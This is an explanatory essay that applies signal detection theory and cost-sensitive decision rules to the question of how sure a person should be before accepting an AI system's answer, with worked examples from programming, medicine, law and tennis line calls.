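# Where to set the threshold for accepting AI answers when mistakes have unequal costs

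## What is decided when a person accepts or rejects an AI answer?

AI systems get some answers wrong, and the person using one usually cannot tell at a glance which. That person still has to accept or reject each answer. Accepting an answer means acting on it as it stands, while rejecting it means using a fallback, such as redoing the work or going with one's own first judgment. For example, a programmer merges a suggested patch or throws it away, and a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report or writes a new one.

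A person can feel any degree of doubt about an AI answer but can only accept or reject it, and either choice can be a mistake. How sure they should be before accepting depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Before weighing the mistakes, we need to describe the possible outcomes, how often the AI is right, and how well the person can tell whether it is right. Signal detection theory, a statistical theory of decisions made on imperfect evidence, provides most of this description.

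### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

If a lawyer files a brief citing a court case that the AI made up, that is a false acceptance. Striking out a real and useful case because it looked made up is a false rejection, and the lawyer may never learn that the case was real.

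Researchers who study how people use AI mostly speak of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure it, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These terms overlap with those in the table, but a false acceptance is a single outcome, while over-reliance is a tendency to follow wrong answers that the person should have rejected. Even a careful reviewer with imperfect evidence will sometimes accept a wrong answer, so one false acceptance doesn't show over-reliance.

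Reliance is also hard to observe. Many studies count how often a person's final decision matches the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this count mixes people who followed the AI with people who had reached the same answer on their own. Some experimenters therefore ask for the person's own answer first, show the AI's, and record how often the person switches. Others measure how far a person's numerical estimate moves toward the AI's.

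The base rate, written π, is the share of AI answers that are right *among the answers the person is deciding on*. This share can be lower than the AI's overall accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, and the AI was right 77% of the time. They assumed that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them, so people only have to decide whether to accept its answer when it disagrees. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. It was therefore right in only about 62% of disagreements, and someone who assumed 77% for those cases would overestimate the advice's accuracy.

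### Evidence that overlaps

Deciding whether to accept an answer is hard because right answers sometimes look wrong and wrong answers sometimes look right. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have readings from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 therefore indicates disease, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, and reading the gauge more carefully would not show which.

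A person checking an AI answer can pick up evidence about whether it is right, though there is no direct measurement like eye pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists cues that someone overseeing an AI system can use, including a violated rule of the field, a mismatch with a trustworthy outside benchmark, and a valid confidence estimate. The overseer must have access to these cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Suppose this evidence can be summarized as a single score for how right the answer looks to that person. Right answers will score higher on average, but some will look odd, perhaps because the method is unfamiliar, and some wrong answers will look impeccable. If we plot one curve of scores for right answers and another for wrong ones, the curves will overlap, as they do for eye pressure.

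The person then draws a line somewhere on this scale and accepts any answer that falls above it. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that the evidence is continuous even though the decision is yes or no, and that nothing in the evidence dictates where the line must go. Wixted also stresses that a person can accept a wrong answer without guessing or being careless, because a wrong answer can look right even when examined properly.

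Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. In a hypothetical mammography example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 women without cancer. If the same radiologist, reading the same images with the same skill, lowered the threshold to 2%, they would catch 95 of the cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of the women without cancer.

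### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory describes the person with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), measures how well the person tells right AI answers from wrong ones. It is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. At *d′* = 0 the curves coincide and the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the line, measured from the point midway between the two centers. It is positive when the person is reluctant to accept answers and demands stronger evidence, and negative when the person accepts them readily.

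In its simplest version the theory takes both curves to be normal distributions (the familiar bell curve) with the same spread. Two formulas then give everything else:

$$\text{share of right answers accepted} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations from its center. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

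The formulas follow from the picture, with zero at the midpoint between the centers of the two curves. The curve for right answers is centered at *d′*/2, the curve for wrong answers is centered at −*d′*/2, and the line is at *c*. The center for right answers is therefore *d′*/2 − *c* above the line. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the share of right answers above the line is Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*). For wrong answers, the share is Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) by the same reasoning.

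A researcher who has watched someone accept and reject answers can run the calculation backwards. Wixted gives the standard versions, in which *z* is the inverse of Φ and turns a share back into a distance:

$$d' = z(\text{right accepted}) - z(\text{wrong accepted})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{right accepted}) + z(\text{wrong accepted})}{2}$$

The percentage of correct decisions doesn't separate how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart from how readily they choose one answer. Wixted illustrates this with two imaginary people in a memory test, who see 25 faces they have studied and 25 new ones and have to say which are old. Participant A gets 84% of both kinds right. Participant B recognizes 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74% correct. Their memories separate old faces from new ones equally well, with a *d′* of 2 for both, even though A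 scores higher. B is just readier to say "old," with a criterion of −1 compared with A's 0.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the usual measures in studies of AI assistance, cannot show whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people demand.

### A reviewer with 1,000 answers

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI answers, of which 900 are right, so the base rate is 90%. The reviewer's sensitivity is 1.5, a value assumed for illustration, and the line is at the midpoint, *c* = 0. By the formulas, the reviewer accepts Φ(0.75), or 77%, of the right answers and Φ(−0.75), or 23%, of the wrong ones.

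The reviewer accepts 696 of the 900 right answers and rejects the other 204. The reviewer also accepts 23 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects the other 77.

The reviewer accepted 719 answers, of which about 3% were wrong, compared with 10% of the AI's raw output. The reviewer rejected the other 281, but nearly three-quarters of those were right. The reviewer judged 77% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong answers correctly, but there were nine times as many right answers, so most of the rejected answers were right. Altogether the reviewer made 227 mistakes. Someone who accepted all 1,000 answers unread would make 100, all of them false acceptances. Whether reviewing the answers was better than accepting them all depends on how much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection.

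Now let the same reviewer move the line half a standard deviation either way, with no change in sensitivity.

| Outcome | *c* = −0.5 (readier) | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 (more reluctant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 805 | 696 | 539 |
| False rejections | 95 | 204 | 361 |
| False acceptances | 40 | 23 | 11 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 77 | 89 |

From one column to the next, one kind of mistake falls and the other rises, but higher sensitivity would reduce both. If *d′* rose from 1.5 to 2 with the line still at the midpoint, false rejections would fall from 204 to 143 and false acceptances from 23 to 16.

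The example assumes two equally wide bell curves. Wixted notes that measured data often depart from this assumption, and variants of the theory exist for that case. There can also be too few wrong answers to measure a reviewer's sensitivity. A batch of 20 answers from this AI would contain about two wrong ones. A reviewer who caught both would have accepted 0% of the wrong answers, for which *z* is infinite and *d′* has no value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, uses a common correction that adds one half to the count and one to the total. This changes 0 out of 2 to 0.5 out of 3, or 17%. *d′* can then be calculated, but with only two wrong answers its value depends heavily on the correction, so the paper recommends estimating sensitivity across several test items.

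### From radar screens to AI oversight

The idea that perception is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, whose 1860 book founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Signal detection theory took shape in the early 1950s, largely in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Acoustics Today (2021) explains the theory's purpose using the example of a radar operator who had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was a plane. The operator's "yes" alone reveals little about how well the operator can see planes, since someone who says yes to every blip misses none. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) worked out the mathematics for an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal with noise. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and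 Swets, 1954) applied the approach to people trying to detect a light against a uniformly lit background.

By the 1980s, machines were doing some of the detecting, and people had shifted to judging the machines' output. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled operators in cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms. When an automatic monitor raises an alert, the operator checks the data and confirms or overrules it. Designers usually tuned the monitor for the best detection and false-alarm rates it could achieve on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best combined performance, because the result depends heavily on how the operator responds to alerts.

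Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to AI oversight. They argue that effective oversight depends on people's ability to detect errors reliably, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Someone has to choose a standard of fairness before an overseer can detect unfairness, because without one there is no fact about whether an output is unfair.

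Studies differ in what they treat as the signal, so anyone comparing their figures has to check. Langer and colleagues and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treat the AI's *error* as the signal. Berger and colleagues build on Langer's approach but treat *correct* advice as the signal, as this section does. Switching between the two leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*. For example, the reluctant reviewer in the table, with *c* = 0.5, rejects 89% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. If those rejections are treated as error reports, the same formulas give *d′* = 1.5 and *c* = −0.5, because a reviewer who is reluctant to accept answers is ready to report errors.

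Other studies do not use the AI's correctness as the signal. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items with the help of an automated aid. *d′* measures how well the students told dangerous bags from harmless ones while seeing the aid's advice. Because it does not measure how well they told the aid's good advice from its bad advice, Zhou's values cannot be used directly in the two acceptance formulas.

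## How confident should a person be before accepting?

A person should accept an answer when accepting it has a lower expected loss than rejecting it. This depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a programmer can either merge an AI-written patch or spend an hour writing one by hand. Merging a wrong patch leads to ten hours of repairs.

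| | Merge the patch | Write it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is right** | 0 hours | 1 hour |
| **Patch is wrong** | 10 hours | 1 hour |

If the patch is right, rejecting it wastes one hour, so a false rejection costs *r* = 1. If the patch is wrong, merging it costs ten hours, but rejecting it would still have meant spending an hour writing a replacement. A false acceptance costs the difference, so *a* = 9. Few tasks have costs this easy to state, but *a* and *r* always measure how much more a mistake costs than the correct decision about the same answer.

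Now let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, given everything the person knows about it. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Rejecting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pr*. The person should accept when

$$(1 - p)\,a < p\,r$$

Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *r*), and dividing by *a* + *r* gives the acceptance threshold:

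$$p > p^* = \frac{a}{a + r}$$

For the programmer, the threshold *p\** is 9/10. At 90% confidence, merging the patch loses one hour on average (a 10% chance of losing ten hours), and writing it by hand also takes one hour.

Expressed as odds, the same rule is *p*/(1 − *p*) > *a*/*r*. Among patches that look as good as this one, more than nine must be right for every one that is wrong.

| Cost ratio *a*/*r* | Acceptance threshold *p\** | Highest tolerable chance of error |
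|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 30 | 97% | 3% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Near the top of this table, a small increase in the percentage makes a large difference. Moving from 90% to 99% cuts the tolerable chance of error to a tenth and corresponds to a false acceptance that is eleven times as harmful.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) showed that only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so both can be measured in hours, dollars or any other shared unit. Elkan also required that each mistake cost more than the correct decision about the same case. If repairing a wrong patch took only half an hour, *a* would be negative, and the programmer should merge every patch no matter how often the AI was wrong.

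The threshold can differ from one answer to the next, even within one job. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a $20 benefit because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $20 payment, *a* is $40 and *r* is $20.40, so the bank should approve it if it is at least 66% likely to be legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, *a* is $1,020 and *r* is $40, so the threshold rises to 96%.

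### From a threshold on probability to a threshold on evidence

People often find it easier to judge how an answer looks than to put a probability on it. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives a form of the rule that suits this case. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. If 80% of right patches pass a certain test and 20% of wrong ones do, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Kaplow stresses that only the ratio counts, so a feature found in 1 in 100 right answers is still strong evidence if only 1 in 1,000 wrong answers have it.

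Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with the base rate π. In odds, it is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The person should accept when the left side is greater than *a*/*r*. Dividing both sides by the base-rate odds leaves the evidence on its own:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \beta^* = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{a}{r}$$

The last step is to turn β\* into a position on the reviewer's scale of scores. At any score *x*, the likelihood ratio is the height of the curve for right answers divided by the height of the curve for wrong ones. With two bell curves of equal spread, centered at *d′*/2 and −*d′*/2, most of the terms cancel:

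$$\frac{e^{-(x - d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x + d'/2)^2/2}} = e^{d'x}$$

The ratio is 1 at the midpoint, where the curves cross, and it grows as answers look better. Setting it equal to β\* and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

$$c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

The base rate appears in β\* but not in *p\**. The person's probability, *p*, already takes everything into account, including how often this AI is right, so *p\** depends only on the costs. A likelihood ratio describes only the evidence, so its threshold, β\*, has to include the base rate.

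A person can become overconfident by counting the base rate twice. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a false acceptance is 30 times as bad as a false rejection, and nothing about the answer itself makes it more or less likely to be right. The answer has a 90% chance of being right, which is below the 97% threshold, so the person should reject it. But someone who is 90% sure only because of the AI's record might treat that record as a further reason to be sure. Multiplying the odds by nine a second time turns 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, or almost 99%, and the person wrongly accepts.

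Leaving out the base rate is also a mistake. If the same AI gives an answer that looks twice as typical of wrong answers as of right ones, the odds that it is right are 9 × ½, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. With a cost ratio of 2, the threshold is 67%, so the person should accept the answer even though it looks wrong. Someone who went by appearance alone would put the probability at 33% and reject it. Kaivanto and Steel found in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (2019) that philosophers writing about how much evidence scientists should demand had almost entirely overlooked base rates.

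### The best criterion for the reviewer with 1,000 answers

The reviewer from the previous section had a sensitivity of 1.5 and saw 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. Suppose a false acceptance costs 9 and a false rejection costs 1. Then β\* = (0.1/0.9) × 9 = 1, and *c\** = 0 because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The high base rate of right answers favors accepting, but the high cost of false acceptance exactly offsets it here.

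With the line at the midpoint, the reviewer makes 204 false rejections, at a cost of 1 each, and about 22.7 false acceptances, at 9 each. Each type of mistake adds about 204, for a total cost of 408. Accepting everything would cost 900 (100 false acceptances), and so would rejecting everything (900 false rejections). Reviewing therefore costs less than half as much as either, even though it leads to more mistakes than accepting everything. Moving the line half a standard deviation in either direction would raise the cost to 456.

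The best criterion changes with the cost ratio. In this table *r* is always 1.

| *a* | β\* | *c\** | False rejections | False acceptances | Total cost | Cost of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | −1.0 | 36 | 60 | 156 | 200 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 204 | 23 | 408 | 900 |
| 30 | 3.3 | +0.8 | 469 | 6 | 650 | 3,000 |

When *a* is 2, the best reviewer lets through 60 of the 100 wrong answers, because catching more would mean rejecting too many right ones. A reviewer who stayed at the midpoint would catch 77 wrong answers, but at a total cost of 249, compared with 200 for accepting every answer unread. When *a* is 30, the best reviewer rejects more than half of the right answers.

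Sensitivity matters too, because *c\** has *d′* in the denominator. If the reviewer's sensitivity were 0.5 and *a* were 2, *c\** would be about −3, so far left that the reviewer would reject fewer than one answer in 1,000. A person who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones should accept nearly everything from this AI, since any answer they reject is much more likely to be right than wrong. With the line at the midpoint, this reviewer would incur a cost of 441, more than twice the cost of not reviewing at all.

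If β\* is above 1, low sensitivity pushes the best criterion the other way, toward rejecting everything. In both cases the evidence is too weak to overturn the choice that the base rate and the costs already favor. Kaivanto and Steel show this pattern in screening for lead poisoning, using a prevalence of 12% and published costs in which a missed case cost about 17 times as much as a false alarm. As the test's ability to separate the two groups approaches zero, the best cutoff moves until the test flags almost everyone.

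They also give a medical example in which the cost ratio and the base rate push the threshold in opposite directions. A published estimate from 1971 put the cost of missing a case of tuberculosis at 400 times the cost of a false alarm, which by itself seems to justify a diagnosis on very little evidence. But at a prevalence of 5 in 10,000, there are about 2,000 healthy people for each patient, so β\* is about 5 and the doctor should demand fairly strong evidence. Kaivanto and Steel applied the same cost ratio to Lusaka province in Zambia, where 87 people in 10,000 had the disease, and β\* fell to 0.28. For a test with a sensitivity of 1, the best share of healthy people to flag rises from under 2% at the lower prevalence to 78% in Lusaka.

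### The same rule in law, medicine and machine learning

Writers in several fields arrived at this rule, usually in their own notation and without mentioning one another's versions. The philosopher Richard Rudner described the idea in 1953 without giving a formula. He argued that scientists should demand more evidence to accept that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse.

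The formula for machines came from the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied pattern recognition systems that can decline to answer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to a 1957 paper by Chow. His better-known *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. In the simplest version, an error costs 1 and declining costs ε, whether or not the machine would have been right, so the machine should decline when its chance of error is above ε. The programmer's problem has the same form. Writing a patch by hand costs a tenth as much as merging a wrong one, so the programmer should tolerate up to a 10% chance of error.

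*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A person using *p\** has the same problem. A programmer with a threshold of 90% who feels 95% sure of patches that are right only 85% of the time will merge patches that should not be accepted.

In law, John Kaplan applied decision theory to verdicts in 1968. Ligertwood (1976) shows in *The Uncertainty of Proof* how to derive the rule that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i), where *D*i is the harm of convicting an innocent person and *D*g the harm of acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11,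 or 91%.

Pauker and Kassirer published a threshold for medical treatment in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as a rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first.

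| Field | Accepting means | Cost of false acceptance (*a*) | Cost of false rejection (*r*) | Threshold as written there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | using the machine's answer | 1 − ε | ε | 1 − ε |
| Law | convicting | *D*i | *D*g | 1/(1 + *D*g/*D*i) |
| Medicine | treating | *H* | *B* | 1/(1 + *B*/*H*) |

Each entry in the last column equals *a*/(*a* + *r*). Elkan brought the general version of this formula to machine learning in a 2001 paper. Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Elkan recommended estimating probabilities first and then applying the threshold that the costs require. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes a worked example based on the paper.

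Many people have derived the same formula, which is good evidence that the algebra is right, but not that the formula is easy to use. Doctors have not used it widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they offer is that doctors apply the formula where it does not fit. In some conditions, such as recurrent blood clots, the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, so the same event enters both the probability and the costs.

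Lawyers have a different objection. Ligertwood imagines a defendant with a bad record and no job, charged with one of a string of burglaries. If the defendant committed them all, an acquittal would do enormous harm, while a wrongful conviction might seem to do little. By Kaplan's formula, a jury could then convict on slight evidence. Ligertwood replies that criminal courts have never allowed this and that their standard of proof does not vary with the consequences. In Australian civil cases, however, Ligertwood found that judges ask for stronger proof of more serious allegations. The objection rests on what a court owes the accused, so it does not rule out holding one software patch to a higher standard than another. But a loan applicant may fairly object if the bank demands more evidence from some applicants than from others.

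Kaplow adds that, in court and elsewhere, the rule holds when a decision affects only what happens next, as in licensing a power plant or choosing a treatment. If people know the threshold and change their behavior because of it, the best threshold also depends on how much harmful conduct it deters and how much useful conduct it discourages. The calculation of *p\** likewise assumes that the threshold doesn't change the supply of answers.

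### Capping one kind of mistake instead

Many people can't or won't put numbers on *a* and *r*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the cost of a rejection is hard to define when it's in different units from the cost of an error. An hour of a radiologist's time and a missed tumor have no obvious common unit.

The main alternative comes from Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run, and gave up on knowing whether any single hypothesis is true. Their method is to cap the rate of one kind of error, for instance at one in a hundred, and then choose the rule that makes the other kind as rare as possible. When there are only two possibilities, the best rule is a threshold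 on the likelihood ratio, as it is when the costs are known.

Neyman and Pearson thought that consequences mattered. They asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and answered that it depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. They said mathematics can only show how to control the two risks, and left the investigator to decide how to balance them.

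Suppose a manager tells the reviewer with 1,000 answers to accept no more than 5% of the wrong ones. By the formula from the previous section, Φ(−0.75 − *c*) must equal 5%, so *c* is about 0.895. The reviewer then accepts 5 wrong answers and 398 right ones, and rejects 502 right ones. Although the manager never mentioned costs, this criterion is best for only one cost ratio. The likelihood ratio at that point is *e* to the power 1.5 × 0.895, or 3.8, and multiplying it by the base-rate odds of 9 gives *a*/*r* ≈ 34. If a false acceptance is only 9 times as costly as a false rejection, the cap raises the total cost from 408 to 547.

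The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. If only half of the answers were right, the same 5% cap and sensitivity would imply a ratio of about 4. Kaivanto and Steel made a similar calculation for the convention in many sciences of allowing a 5% chance of accepting an effect that does not exist. For an experiment with a sensitivity of 2, the convention is the best choice only if the odds against the hypothesis, multiplied by the cost ratio, equal 3.63. In a field that tests ten false hypotheses for each true one, a false discovery would therefore have to be less costly than a missed one, which few defenders of the convention believe. The implied costs are the ones that would justify the threshold, and the people who chose it may never have considered them.

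Other caps lead to the same result. Franc and colleagues compared Chow's model, in which rejection has a stated cost, with two models that leave the cost out. One caps the error rate among accepted answers and accepts as many as it can. The other fixes the share of answers to accept and minimizes the errors among them. They proved that the best strategy in all three is to accept an answer when its expected error cost is below some threshold. Each cap therefore corresponds to a cost of rejection. For example, if a team has time to redo only 100 of the 1,000 answers, the implied cost ratio is about 2.6.

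A cap on errors among accepted answers limits their average error rate, not the chance that any one answer is wrong. Suppose the manager wants no more than 2% of accepted answers to be wrong. This reviewer can then accept any answer that is at least 95% likely to be right, because most accepted answers are well above that threshold and pull the average error rate down. The implied cost ratio is 18. The reviewer could easily misread the cap as requiring each answer to be at least 98% likely to be right, which would be far too strict and would imply a ratio of 49.

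The strongest argument for caps is that they are often easier to agree on than cost ratios, and an auditor can check them. If one manager puts the cost ratio at 20 and another at 50, the best criteria would let through 10% and 3% of the wrong answers, but the two can agree on a 5% cap without agreeing on the ratio. An auditor can recheck a random sample of accepted answers to see how many are wrong, and add known wrong answers to the queue to see how many the reviewer lets through. Counting answers this way can't confirm a cost ratio, such as a claim that a false acceptance is 34 times as bad as a false rejection.

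But a cap can stop being a good choice without anyone noticing. If the AI improves and the cap on accepting wrong answers stays at 5%, the reviewer keeps rejecting the same share of right answers to catch fewer and fewer wrong ones. A shared threshold can also treat groups unequally. Kaivanto and Steel cite a study that found tuberculosis to be 15 times as common in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons as in the state's general population. Testing prisoners with the cutoff that suits everyone else misses cases that a lower cutoff would catch, which can amount to valuing prisoners' lives less.

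Anyone who sets a cap can guard against this by working out the cost ratio it implies and asking whether they would defend that ratio openly. With this reviewer's sensitivity and base rate, a software team that adopts the 5% cap is willing to waste 34 hours rewriting good patches to stop one bad patch that would have wasted nine hours.

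## What do the two kinds of mistake cost, and who pays?

The programmer in the previous section could reject a patch and write a correct one in an hour, but most fallbacks are less reliable. A radiologist who discards an AI-drafted report may misread the scan too, especially if it is hard to read. The costs *a* and *r* therefore depend on how reliable the fallback is. They also depend on whose losses are counted, because the reviewer, the employer and the patient each bear a different part.

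### When the fallback can also be wrong

Let *H* be the cost of using a wrong answer, whoever produced it, and *k* the cost of redoing the work. The redone answer is right with probability *h*₁ if the AI was right and *h*₀ if the AI was wrong. *h*₀ is usually lower, since cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

| | Accept | Reject and redo |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 0 | *k* + (1 − *h*₁)*H* |
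| **AI is wrong** | *H* | *k* + (1 − *h*₀)*H* |

Each mistake costs the difference between the two entries in its row:

$$r = k + (1 - h_1)H$$

$$a = H - k - (1 - h_0)H = h_0H - k$$

Suppose *H* = 100, *k* = 5, *h*₁ = 0.9 and *h*₀ = 0.6. Then *r* = 15 and *a* = 55, and the acceptance threshold, *a*/(*a* + *r*), is 79%. Someone who assumed that redone work is always right would get *r* = 5, *a* = 95 and a threshold of 95%.

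The two thresholds lead to opposite decisions about an answer that is 85% likely to be right. Accepting it costs 15 on average. Redoing it costs 19.5 on average: 5 for the work, 8.5 for the chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and 6 for the chance that both answers are wrong. The person should therefore accept the answer.

The threshold falls quickly as the fallback gets worse at fixing the AI's mistakes:

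| *h*₀ | *a* | *r* | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 55 | 15 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 15 | 25% |

Below *h*₀ = 0.05, redoing the work costs more than it saves even when the AI is certainly wrong.

Sometimes the person already has their own answer when they see that the AI disagrees. Going back to their own answer costs nothing, so *k* = 0. Two different answers can't both be right, so *h*₁ = 0. The threshold becomes *h*₀/(1 + *h*₀), which is never above 50%. If all wrong answers are equally bad, this means following whichever answer is more likely to be right.

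People can easily overstate the cost of a mistake by forgetting to subtract the cost they would have had without it. Kaivanto and Steel point out that missing a disease does little harm if no treatment exists, however terrible the disease is. In the lead-poisoning figures they use, a missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case cost $4,361, so the miss itself cost $1,798.

### Costs that fall on the reviewer

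Often the reviewer redoes the work while wrong answers harm someone else. If the reviewer in the example bears all of *k* but only a fifth of *H*, then *H* is 20 for this person, *a* and *r* are both 7, and the threshold is 50% instead of 79%. A reviewer who bore less than a twelfth of the harm would serve their own interests best by accepting everything.

Other private costs can be added in the same way. If every rejection carries an extra cost *e*, such as having to write a justification, the threshold falls by *e*/(*a* + *r*). If every acceptance carries an extra cost *v*, such as looking lazy, the threshold rises by *v*/(*a* + *r*). Blame comes only after a mistake, so it increases *a* when the mistake is accepting a wrong answer and *r* when it is rejecting a correct one.

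McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modeled blame for overruling an algorithm. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime. In their model this adds a penalty Δ to the cost of a false rejection, and the judge's private threshold becomes

$$\frac{a}{a + r + \Delta}$$

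With *a* = 55, *r* = 15 and a penalty of 40, the threshold drops from 79% to 50%. The reviewer then accepts answers that are 60% or 70% likely to be right, although the organization would want them redone. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest having the algorithm make fewer of the recommendations that people are afraid to override, and give no recommendation when it is least certain. Reviewers then get less information, but they can use what they know without fear of the penalty.

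Some evidence suggests that overruling an AI brings extra blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed too, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The radiologist therefore faced more legal risk after a false rejection than after a false acceptance, even though the patient's injury was the same. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

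However, following the AI does not always protect a doctor. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 2,808 people in the United States and Germany a story about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated a doctor who accepted the advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it at 4.74. German physicians showed a similar gap. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted or rejected it received about the same ratings. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a personal reason to accept standard advice, but little such reason to accept or reject nonstandard advice.

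Both experiments used invented cases, and real juries hear far more evidence. But doctors may act on fear of blame whether or not real juries would behave this way. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about their legal position when they override the AI.

Professional tennis offers evidence that people shift their threshold to avoid the more awkward mistake. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have a camera system, Hawk-Eye, overturn it in front of the crowd. Reversing a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point, but a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared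 officials' first calls with and without this review. With review, mistaken "in" calls on balls within 20 mm of the line rose by 8.6 percentage points, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1.

Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, but the shift remained when the researchers compared the same events before and after adoption. That estimate was less precise. Overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not get worse, so the error rate alone would not have revealed the change.

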